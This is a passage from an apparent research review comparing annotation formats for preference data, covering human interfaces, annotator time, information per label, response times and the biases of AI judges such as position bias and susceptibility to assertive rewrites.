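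All of this evidence comes from workers sorting short tweets into categories, not comparing two long responses from an AI assistant. The closest equivalent in assistant training is a screen with several attribute scores, such as the five in *HelpSteer*.

Earlier items can also influence a judgment. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed texts seemed more objective when they followed several highly subjective ones. This is one person's impression, but the paper also cites a 2024 study by Beck and colleagues that found order effects in labels for hate speech and offensive language.

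An annotator might give an assistant's ordinary response a 3 after a series of excellent ones and a 4 after a series of poor ones. Giving each annotator the items in a different random order keeps this effect from falling on the same responses every time. The effect should be smaller in comparisons, because both responses in a pair follow the same earlier items.

### Splitting responses into claims

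The DxHF interface helps annotators compare long responses by breaking them into short statements. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information, keeping the original words as far as possible. For example, a sentence about an actor's career becomes separate claims that he has acting roles, has written two short films, has directed two short films and is developing his first feature.

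A second model scores each claim's relevance to the conversation, and the screen shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. Lines connect similar claims in the two responses, with a keyword on each line. Pointing at a claim highlights its counterparts and the sentence it came from. Annotators can hide the claims and read only the full text.

Shi and colleagues tested the interface with 160 native English speakers, who each judged five pairs of responses with it and five on a plain side-by-side screen. The pairs came from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers chose responses of similar length, each with at least five sentences, and left out conversations that needed specialist knowledge. A judgment counted as accurate if it matched the preference recorded in the dataset.

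Across 800 judgments per screen, accuracy was 61.6% on the plain screen and 66.3% with DxHF, which took an average of 18 seconds longer. The gain rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out the answers participants were most certain about. Many participants said they would use DxHF for complex questions and the plain screen for simple ones.

The improvement was statistically significant, but it was measured on only ten pairs of responses, and a different ten could have given a different result. The recorded preferences may also be wrong, since Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with the annotators. So closer agreement with the dataset is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that participants made better choices.

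It is also unclear which features of DxHF help. Another 36 people used the full version, one without the connecting lines and one without the grey shading, judging three pairs with each. Their judgments matched the dataset 66.7% of the time with the full version, 65.7% without the lines and 63% without the shading. With 108 judgments per version, those gaps amount to one and four judgments. Participants did rate the full version as more useful.

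The researchers warn that DxHF is unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence, which depend on the text as a whole. One participant worried that people might analyse the claims without forming an overall impression of the response. DxHF also poses a risk for training data because a language model determines which claims look important. If it shaded a safety warning in light grey, annotators might overlook the warning, and the reward model would learn to undervalue it.

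### Marking passages and writing reasons

Annotators can also mark the passages they like or dislike. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) uses a side-by-side screen where annotators highlight passages in both responses and choose a reason for each highlight in a pop-up window. They then give reasons for liking or disliking each response as a whole, and pick the better one last. This order may keep annotators from deciding early and then looking for evidence to support their decision.

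*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar feature in live chat. Twenty people did one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, which let them highlight passages in green or red and attach comments. The researchers then coded each piece of feedback.

| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the task's goals | 32.5% | 58.4% |
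| Feedback specific enough to act on | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Clearly expressed feedback | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| Characters per message with feedback | 242 | 585 |

The difference in clarity was not statistically significant. Some of the other gains may come partly from the highlights themselves, which already show which passage needs to change. FeedbackGPT also adds highlighted passages to the user's message, which may account for some of the extra length. Participants were about equally satisfied with the final texts from both systems, and nine of the twenty felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them.

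FeedbackGPT had several other new features, including one that asked users clarifying questions, so the study can't isolate the effect of highlighting. The study also measured the quality of people's comments rather than the reliability of their preferences, so it doesn't test whether highlighting makes annotators' choices more careful.

NVIDIA's annotators had to write a reason for every preference in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Having to explain a choice could make people read more closely. It could also make them rely more on differences that are easy to put into words, such as a missing fact, and less on a vague sense that one response reads better. All the annotators wrote reasons, so we can't tell from the data whether doing so changed their preferences.

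Wang and colleagues tested whether the written reasons are useful for training and found that they did not improve a model trained to name the better response. A model trained to write a justification first scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while one trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored 91.5.

### Hidden names, timing and formatting

Designers usually hide which model wrote each response, since annotators might favour a famous name. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) revealed the names only after each vote, and the user study in *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) kept them hidden throughout. Neither study compared this precaution with a screen that showed the names.

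Koo and colleagues found that real model names strongly affected AI judges' choices, but they did not repeat that test with people. They did show people a false claim that 85% of others preferred one of the responses, and people chose that response in 47% of cases. The figure was 35% when the added sentence was irrelevant, such as a remark that one system liked oranges and apples. The difference suggests that a response's supposed popularity influences people, and a well-known name could work in the same way. Hiding the names is easy, so it makes sense even without a direct test.

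Copilot Arena also shows how small details of a screen can affect votes. It offers programmers two pieces of code inside their editor, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top one, and pressing Shift and Tab together accepts the bottom one. The extra key could bias votes towards the top, so it is especially important that Chi and colleagues randomized the order. They also waited until both pieces were ready before showing either, because a faster model might otherwise gain votes for its speed.

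In early trials, the top suggestion continued a line the programmer had already started, so only part of it appeared in the grey text used for suggestions. The bottom suggestion was entirely grey. The difference seemed likely to confuse people, so the researchers made both entirely grey.

A similar problem arises with chat responses, which many models format in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and lists. If the annotation screen displays the code without converting it, a well-organised answer appears full of stray asterisks and number signs, and annotators may prefer a plain one. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of disagreements shows that people notice formatting, but it did not vary the display, so it can't show how many preferences would change if the same responses appeared with and without the formatting. Until someone measures that, the safest choice is to show annotators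 the responses as users will see them.

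## How much annotator time does each format take, and what does it buy?

Developers pay annotators for their time, so a format that produces better labels can still be a poor choice if each label takes much longer. Few researchers have timed several formats on the same material.

### Six formats on the clock

Ou and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in 2022 and published it in October 2026. They assigned 360 people to six formats, with 30 people for each combination of format and task. Participants rated one option, compared two, rated several, or ranked several. The ranking format had three versions: without ties, with ties, and with gaps showing how far apart the options were. Every format allowed an "I don't know" answer.

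Each participant worked on three news articles or three photos. From the fifth round on, software used the earlier answers to choose settings for the next summaries or colour adjustments. Participants stopped when they were satisfied, or after 20 rounds.

The paper's statistical models imply the approximate figures below, assuming that the times are in seconds and that each ranking had four options.

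| Measure | Comparing two | Ranking four with distances |
|---|---|---|
| Time per screen, summaries | 40 s | 70 s |
| Time per summary | 19 s | 18 s |
| Time per screen, photos | 7 s | 22 s |
| Time per photo | 3.4 s | 5.5 s |
| Rounds per article | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Rounds per photo | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Ranking took longer per screen than comparing pairs, but the time per summary was not detectably different. The researchers say the same about photos, although in their results pairs were significantly faster per photo. The other formats with several options took about as long as ranking with distances.

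Rating a single summary took about as long as comparing two, so single ratings were the slowest format per item. People also went through more rounds with single ratings than with pairs. Showing more than two options did not clearly reduce the number further.

These figures probably understate the time pairs take. After the first four rounds, the software always included the best settings found so far, so one of the two options in a pair was often familiar, but only one of the four in a ranking. Annotators of AI responses usually have to read a new prompt and new responses each time.

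### Did ranking with distances do best?

Ou and colleagues say that ranking with distances produced significantly higher utility than every other format in both tasks. Utility here means the participants' own ratings or, for formats without ratings, the software's estimate of how much they liked the options. The paper's detailed results support the claim for photos but not for summaries:

| Format | Utility for summaries, against ranking with distances | Utility for photos, against ranking with distances |
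|---|---|---|
| One rating | Lower | Lower |
| Pair | Higher | Lower |
| Several ratings | No significant difference | Lower |
| Ranking without ties | No significant difference | Lower |
| Ranking with ties | No significant difference | Lower |

The result for pairs of summaries could be missing a minus sign. Even if it is, three of the five differences for summaries could easily be due to chance. People were also about equally satisfied with the final results from pairs and from ranking with distances. The summaries got shorter over the rounds, as intended, but no closer to human-written ones.

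Each format also used a different optimiser to choose the next options, although the one for rankings was a modified version of the one for pairs, so some of the differences in utility may come from the optimisers. Each optimiser adjusted only four or five settings to suit one person, and nobody trained a reward model on the answers. The study is therefore better evidence about how long each format takes than about which labels would train a better assistant.

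Participants recorded the most ties when ranking with distances, but each ranking of four options has six pairs that could tie, compared with one when there are two options. Participants tied roughly 17% of possible pairs when ranking summaries with distances and 25% when comparing two summaries. For photos, the figures were roughly 17% and 6%. The optimisers for pairs and rankings discarded ties, so the ties did not help to choose the next options.

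People who ranked summaries without a tie option answered "I don't know" roughly once per article, about seven times as often as those who ranked with distances. Some who gave that answer presumably meant that two summaries were equally good, so removing the tie option may cause ties to be recorded as uncertainty.

### Three labels on one pair, or one label on each of three?

A developer who can afford three judgments can collect one label on each of three pairs or three labels on the same pair. Suppose either response is equally likely to be the better one, and an annotator identifies it with probability p. The label then carries this much information, in bits:

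$$1 + p \log_2 p + (1 - p) \log_2 (1 - p)$$

A label that is always right carries 1 bit of information, and one chosen by coin flip carries none. The table compares the two ways of using three judgments, assuming that annotators make mistakes independently.

| Chance that a label is right | One label | Three labels on different pairs | Majority of three labels on one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
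| 75% | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.59 | 0.82 |

An accuracy of 75% is realistic. Two people who are each right 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of pairs, close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and annotators. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices, which by the same reasoning suggests that each choice matched the person's lasting preference about 80% of the time.

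Labelling different pairs gives more information than labelling the same pair repeatedly, at every level of accuracy. A majority vote of three raises accuracy from 75% to 84% but discards the difference between a 3–0 vote and a 2–1 vote. Keeping the individual votes raises the information from 0.37 to 0.45 bits, which is still less than the 0.57 bits from labelling three different pairs once each.

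Small gains in accuracy are worth a lot of extra annotator time. A label that is right 75% of the time carries nearly three times as much information as one that is right 65% of the time, so a format that produces this gain is worth using even if it takes twice as long. DxHF's improvement from 61.6% to 66.3% doubles the information per label, which justifies its extra 18 seconds if a plain comparison takes more than 18 seconds.

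Repeated labels are still worthwhile when new pairs are expensive, such as when a doctor has to write each prompt. If annotators are 75% accurate, a majority vote of three gives more information for the money than single judgments on more pairs once preparing a pair costs more than about one judgment. If the developer keeps the individual votes, that threshold drops to about half the cost of a judgment.

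They are also useful in a test set. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model will score only 75%, and the developer can't tell a model's errors from the annotators' errors.

Disagreement between repeated labels can also help with training. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, which has four labels per pair. Their method uses the Plackett-Luce model to rank comparisons instead of responses, so that pairs with more agreement get a larger score gap. It scored 3.0 points higher than a plain Bradley-Terry model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and matched the plain model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.

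However, that saving is measured in pairs rather than judgments. Seventy pairs with four labels each take 280 judgments, which could instead have covered 280 pairs labeled once each. Kaufmann and colleagues did not test that alternative, so their result shows that existing repeated labels are worth using but does not show that developers should collect more of them.

### The price of written feedback

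Written feedback takes longer than a comparison but lets annotators explain what is wrong. In a 2023 summarization study by Scheurer and colleagues, annotators took about three times as long to write feedback as to compare two summaries, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024).

At 75% accuracy, a written comment would therefore need to provide more information than three comparisons, which together provide 0.57 bits. A comment that identifies a false date could easily provide that much, but only if the training method can use it. Scheurer and colleagues found written feedback more effective than comparisons for training a summariser, whereas NVIDIA's written reasons did not improve its reward models. Chaudhari and colleagues note that written feedback has no simple place in the usual training procedure.

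### Response time as a free signal

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. A website can easily record decision time, so several researchers have tried to use it to measure preference strength.

Most of them rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, someone comparing two options gathers noisy evidence until the evidence for one option reaches a threshold. The evidence builds up faster when the difference between the options is larger. Without the decision times, the model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley-Terry.

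*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a simple consequence of this model:

$$\text{preference strength} = \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average decision time}}$$

where a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1. Suppose people choose A every time in two different comparisons, taking an average of 2 seconds for one and 4 seconds for the other. The choices are identical, but the estimated strengths are 0.5 and 0.25. The times add little when preferences are weak, because the choices themselves then vary enough to show it.

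The researchers tested the method in simulations based on three datasets of real choices and response times. With a fixed amount of total time, it identified a person's favourite option more reliably than using choices alone did. It also beat a strategy of focusing on evenly matched pairs, which take longer to judge and are hard to identify in advance.

That extra time matters for methods like Swiss InfoGain, because the measure Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos use to choose pairs doesn't account for it. The effect should be modest, though. Under the drift-diffusion model, an even match takes about 1.3 times as long to decide as a pair with an 88% favourite, but scores about 2.4 times as high on their measure.

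*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) adapted the idea to neural reward models, using a loss that is less sensitive to errors in the predicted response times. This loss outperformed the standard one on a dataset of AI-generated images. However, the researchers used an existing reward model to simulate both the choices and the times, so the test assumed that times follow the drift-diffusion model.

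Response times could also help when the minority has the stronger preference, because a count of choices doesn't measure strength. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that timed choices can reveal the average preference even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice.

Their proof assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. Otherwise, a cautious annotator with a strong preference could look like a quick one with a weak preference. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 98 people's choices between money now and more money later. It scored about 0.998, compared with 0.994 for choices alone, where 1 is a perfect match with the average of the individual preferences. The improvement is small, and the choices were much simpler than comparing two AI responses.

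Of these tests, only the one by Kaufmann and colleagues used real response times from annotators comparing AI responses. They compared times only within the same annotator, since some people are always slower, and grouped the comparisons by text length. The times still did not improve the reward model. Annotators' "slight" and "clear" labels raised its RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which could be chance.

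The researchers suspect that MultiPref's annotation process hid the signal, because annotators also had to rate preference strength, answer questions about specific qualities and justify their choices. At 240 words a minute, two 300-word responses take two and a half minutes to read, so differences in reading speed could mask a difference of a few seconds in decision time. A careless annotator who clicks immediately would also appear to have a strong preference.

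A better test would record when annotators choose a response and ask any other questions afterwards. It should also repeat some pairs to check whether annotators are more likely to make the same choice again when their first choice was quick than when it was slow.

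## Does the format matter when the judge is a language model?

Developers often use a language model instead of a person to judge responses. The model can rate responses, compare them or score their attributes, as a human annotator does, and its answers go into the same training losses. Like people, AI judges give different answers in different formats, but not always for the same reasons.

### How UltraFeedback turned scores into pairs

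Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, an influential early dataset of AI judgments. For each of 63,967 prompts, they collected four responses from a pool of 17 models and showed them to GPT-4 together. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using written definitions of the scores, and explained its ratings.

The researchers averaged each response's four ratings to make training pairs. A response rated 5, 4, 4 and 5 averages 4.5, so it is the chosen response when paired with one that averages 4. The difference of 0.5, rescaled to between 0 and 1, sets the margin in the reward model's loss.

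Four responses form six pairs, so the prompts could have supplied 383,802 pairs. The dataset has 340,025, and most of the missing 11% were presumably ties. Averaging four ratings makes ties rarer because the average can take 17 values, while a single rating can take only 5.

GPT-4 also gave each response an overall score, seeing only one response at a time. A reward model trained on the averaged ratings predicted human choices slightly better than one trained on the overall scores (71.0% against 69.9% across four datasets). Cui and colleagues suggest that rating qualities separately makes the assessment more precise, or that seeing four responses together kept GPT-4's scoring consistent. The two methods differed in both respects, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

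### Ratings and comparisons from the same AI judge

Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 both rate and compare the responses in about 42,000 pairs. The two formats gave different results for 58% of pairs, almost the same share as for their human annotators. As with the annotators, most mismatches were pairs that tied in only one format (49.1% of all pairs), while 8.9% had opposite winners.

GPT-3.5's judgments in the two formats matched for 42% of pairs, but it tied so often that random labels in the same proportions would have matched for 38%, giving a kappa of only 0.06. When both formats produced a winner, the winners were opposite in more than a third of cases. Differences between annotators can't explain this, because GPT-3.5 was the only judge.

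Many of the ties may come from the way the researchers dealt with the order of the responses.

### Position bias and the ties it creates

AI judges can favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Cui and colleagues found this bias in SteamSHP, a small model that reads two responses and picks the better one. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, it chose the response humans preferred 72.0% of the time when that response came first and 38.8% when it came second. The order must therefore have changed its answer for at least 33% of the pairs.

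The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the model twice, swapping the order of the responses. Bansal and colleagues kept GPT-3.5's choice if it picked the same response both times and recorded "equal" if it did not. They dropped the "equal" comparisons, 47.1% of the total, before training the reward model.

Comparing each pair in both orders also adds to the cost. Covering the ten pairs among a prompt's five responses this way takes 20 queries, while rating each response takes five. The researchers spent $600 on comparisons and $150 on ratings.

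Recording every reversal as a tie loses information. Suppose a judge gives these probabilities of choosing response A:

| Pair | A shown first | A shown second | Swap rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 45% | Tie | 67.5% for A |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | Tie | 50% for A |
| 3 | 55% | 10% | Tie | 32.5% for A |

In all three pairs, the judge is more likely to choose whichever response comes first, so each pair counts as a tie under the swap rule. Averaging the probabilities shows that only the second pair is even. The average can serve directly as a soft label.

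A reversal may also be random. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes a measure of how much a judge's answers change when the order of the two responses is swapped, and notes that this measure captures both position bias and random variation. Asking the judge twice with the responses in the same order would show how much of the change is random.

Ties from the swap rule are therefore different from ties that a judge gives as its verdict, which can be rare. On one set of prompts in Cui and colleagues' evaluation, the majority verdict of three people was a tie in 17.6% of comparisons, while GPT-4 gave a tie in 8.8% and Claude 3 Sonnet in 1.4%.

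### Are comparisons easier to mislead?

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that AI judges are easier to mislead when they compare responses than when they score them. They tested four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They instructed another model to rewrite some responses to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing the facts or any mistakes. They call these added features distractors.

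In one experiment, each judge chose between two answers to questions from MT-Bench. The researchers then added one of three distractors to the losing answer and asked again. The judges switched to the altered answer in about 35% of cases when comparing the two answers, but in about 9% when scoring each answer from 1 to 7. All three distractors had nearly the same effect, and the larger models were not consistently harder to mislead.

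These figures need some caution because MT-Bench questions are open-ended, so a more confident answer might reasonably count as better. The researchers also didn't test a neutral rewrite, which would have shown how often any change of wording flips a result. The count also favours scores, because an answer that moves from behind to tied isn't counted as a flip.

The other experiment had correct answers. Each of its 400 prompts came with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and the judges had to consider only those rules. When both responses followed every rule and one also had a distractor, the right verdict was a tie. Judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of these pairs, depending on the judge, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when they compared the responses directly.

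A judge that gave every response the same score would also do well on that test. Pairs in which one response broke a rule provide stronger evidence, because a tie is then a mistake. The judge usually identified the better response in both formats, especially when the other response broke two or three rules. When the researchers made the rule-breaking response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate for responses that broke one or two rules, but scores stayed about as accurate.

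Swapping the order of the responses doesn't solve this problem, because an assertive response sounds assertive in either position. Tripathi and colleagues had already combined the judges' answers from both orders. However, they did not test judges that write out their reasoning before answering, which might be less affected.

### Why scores bunch together

Scores that rarely change are less useful if they don't distinguish good responses from bad ones. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 AI judges rate pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, seeing one response at a time and rating it ten times on each scale. On the scale from 1 to 10, some judges gave even the responses that GPT-4 had rejected an average of 7 to 8. The researchers' explanation is that most responses look good when there is nothing to compare them with.

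The ratings also changed from run to run. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

The table shows how often two judges' ratings put a pair in the same order as GPT-4.

| Judge | Scale | Same order | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
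| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The ten-point scale produced fewer ties than the five-point scale. For Llama, correct orderings rose by 11.1 percentage points and wrong ones by 4.3. For InternLM, correct orderings rose by 17.4 points and wrong ones by 17.8, so breaking its ties was no better than chance.

Giving most responses similar ratings can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. In Bansal and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5's ratings differed from the combined rating of three people by 0.9 points on average, while a fourth person's differed by 1.08. But GPT-3.5 mostly gave 5s and 6s out of 7, and a judge that stays close to the typical rating will seldom be far off, even if it can't tell better responses from worse ones.

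### Recovering finer scores from the model's probabilities

Before a language model writes a score, it calculates a probability for each possible next token. Normally, the software picks one score and discards the other probabilities. The expected score uses all of them:

$$\text{expected score} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k \times p(k)$$

where p(k) is the probability of the score k. Suppose a judge gives two responses these probabilities:

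| Response | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% | 10% | 8 | 7.9 |
| B | 5% | 60% | 35% | 8 | 8.3 |

The responses tie if the software always picks the most likely score for each. If it instead samples each score according to its probability, they tie 47% of the time, B wins 43% and A wins 10%. If it compares expected scores, B always wins. A developer who can't see the probabilities can get nearly the same result by averaging many sampled scores, but this takes more computation.

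Girrbach and colleagues compared expected scores with ordinary scores on ten sets of pairs with known preferences, breaking ties in the ordinary scores at random. Using expected scores raised average accuracy from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 74% to 80% for Phi-4, but lowered it from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B. They attribute the drop to poorly calibrated probabilities.

Qwen3 still seems to have had the information needed to judge the responses. Its accuracy was 78% both when the researchers asked whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score, and when they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. A developer should therefore check expected scores against known preferences before relying on them.

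Expected scores made little difference when the goal was to match individual ratings. For Llama, their average correlation with the reference ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.61 for ordinary scores. The reference ratings were mostly on a five-point scale, so a finer score could do little to improve the match.

### Does the range of the scale matter?

Li and colleagues also gave six AI judges the same 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales as their students. The judges' average scores matched the students' most closely on the 0–5 scale and least closely on the 0–10 scale. The best range differed between tasks, though, and MT-Bench did not follow the overall pattern.

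The judges were fairly consistent across the three rating ranges when they rated how similar two sentences were or how toxic a text was. The judges, especially the weaker ones, were much less consistent when they rated MT-Bench answers and summaries. For such tasks, a developer can't assume that an 8 out of 10 means the same as a 4 out of 5.

The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily conflict with Girrbach and colleagues' better results on a ten-point scale. Li and colleagues measured how closely the scores matched, so a judge that added one point to every score would do worse. Girrbach and colleagues counted how many pairs the judge put in the right order, which the extra point would not change.

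### Evidence in favour of comparisons

Other researchers find comparisons more trustworthy than scores. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI judges' comparisons were more stable than their scores and closer to human judgments. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on videos of robots and found that the models' comparisons matched human experts' rankings better than their scores did.

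In 20.15% of pairs in the training data, the scores and the direct comparison gave opposite orders. The method treats the comparisons as correct and changes the scores as little as possible to fit them. Suppose responses A, B, C and D score 2, 1, 5 and 3, but the comparisons rank them B, D, A, C from worst to best. In that order, the scores are 1, 3, 2 and 5. D and A are the wrong way round, so the method replaces both scores with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3.

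This removes every contradiction by design, so the absence of contradictions doesn't show that the new scores are more accurate. When the researchers applied the expected-score method from *TrustJudge* (2025) to the same data, they still found contradictions in 20.46% of pairs. Expected scores can separate tied responses, but they can't resolve a real conflict between two formats.

Contradiction rates from different papers are hard to compare. The *TrustRoboReward* figures include only pairs that the two formats rank in opposite orders, while *TrustJudge*, like Bansal and colleagues, also counts pairs that tie in only one format.

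Changing scores to fit comparisons makes sense only if the comparisons are more accurate. If an AI judge prefers responses with an assertive tone, this method would carry that bias into the scores. Robot videos may be a favourable case, since a judge can see which robot got further by comparing two videos, and there is no assertive wording to sway the choice. Comparisons may therefore work best when the relevant difference is small but visible, and scores may work best when an irrelevant difference stands out. No study has tested both situations with the same judges.

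Developers can also try to improve the scores themselves. For *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write five key features that a good answer to the prompt should have, then score each response on a five-point scale by how well it met them. They paired responses with different scores, leaving out pairs whose scores differed by 2.5 points or more because those would be too easy.

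People agreed with the resulting order for 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. Cui and colleagues report only 59.7% agreement between GPT-4 and individual annotators, but their annotators could choose a tie, so chance agreement was 33% instead of 50%. Zhou and colleagues also left out pairs with equal scores, which are the hardest to order. Their result shows that separate scores can order pairs in a way people mostly agree with, but it doesn't show how much the list of key features contributed.

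### Which human findings carry over?

AI judges resemble people in several ways. Their ratings conflict with their comparisons mainly because of ties, and a finer scale helps only if they can use it consistently. Their comparisons can also contradict one another. Tripathi and colleagues found that when Llama 3 70B preferred A to B and B to C, it failed to prefer A to C in 7.6% of cases.

An AI judge's preference between two responses can also change depending on what other responses it sees. When the researchers gave the same model three responses and replaced one, its preference between the other two reversed in 7.1% of cases if the replaced response came last and 13.5% if it came first. Scoring four responses together, as in *UltraFeedback*, may keep a judge's standards steady, but it could make each score depend on the other three responses.

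Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA describe their human annotators' position bias as small compared with that of AI judges. But the bias is easier to measure in an AI judge, because a model can judge the same pair again with no memory of its first answer.

Repeating a judgment is less useful when the answers all come from one language model. Three human annotators can show that people disagree about a response, but three answers from one model mostly show how random its judgments are. Averaging them reduces the randomness but not any bias they share. For example, Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it, and asking it again would not remove that bias.

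Tripathi and colleagues tested only AI judges, so it is unclear whether scoring would also protect people from distractors. Crowdworkers do miss more factual errors when a response sounds assertive. Giving the study's rewritten responses to two groups of annotators, one scoring and one comparing, would test this.
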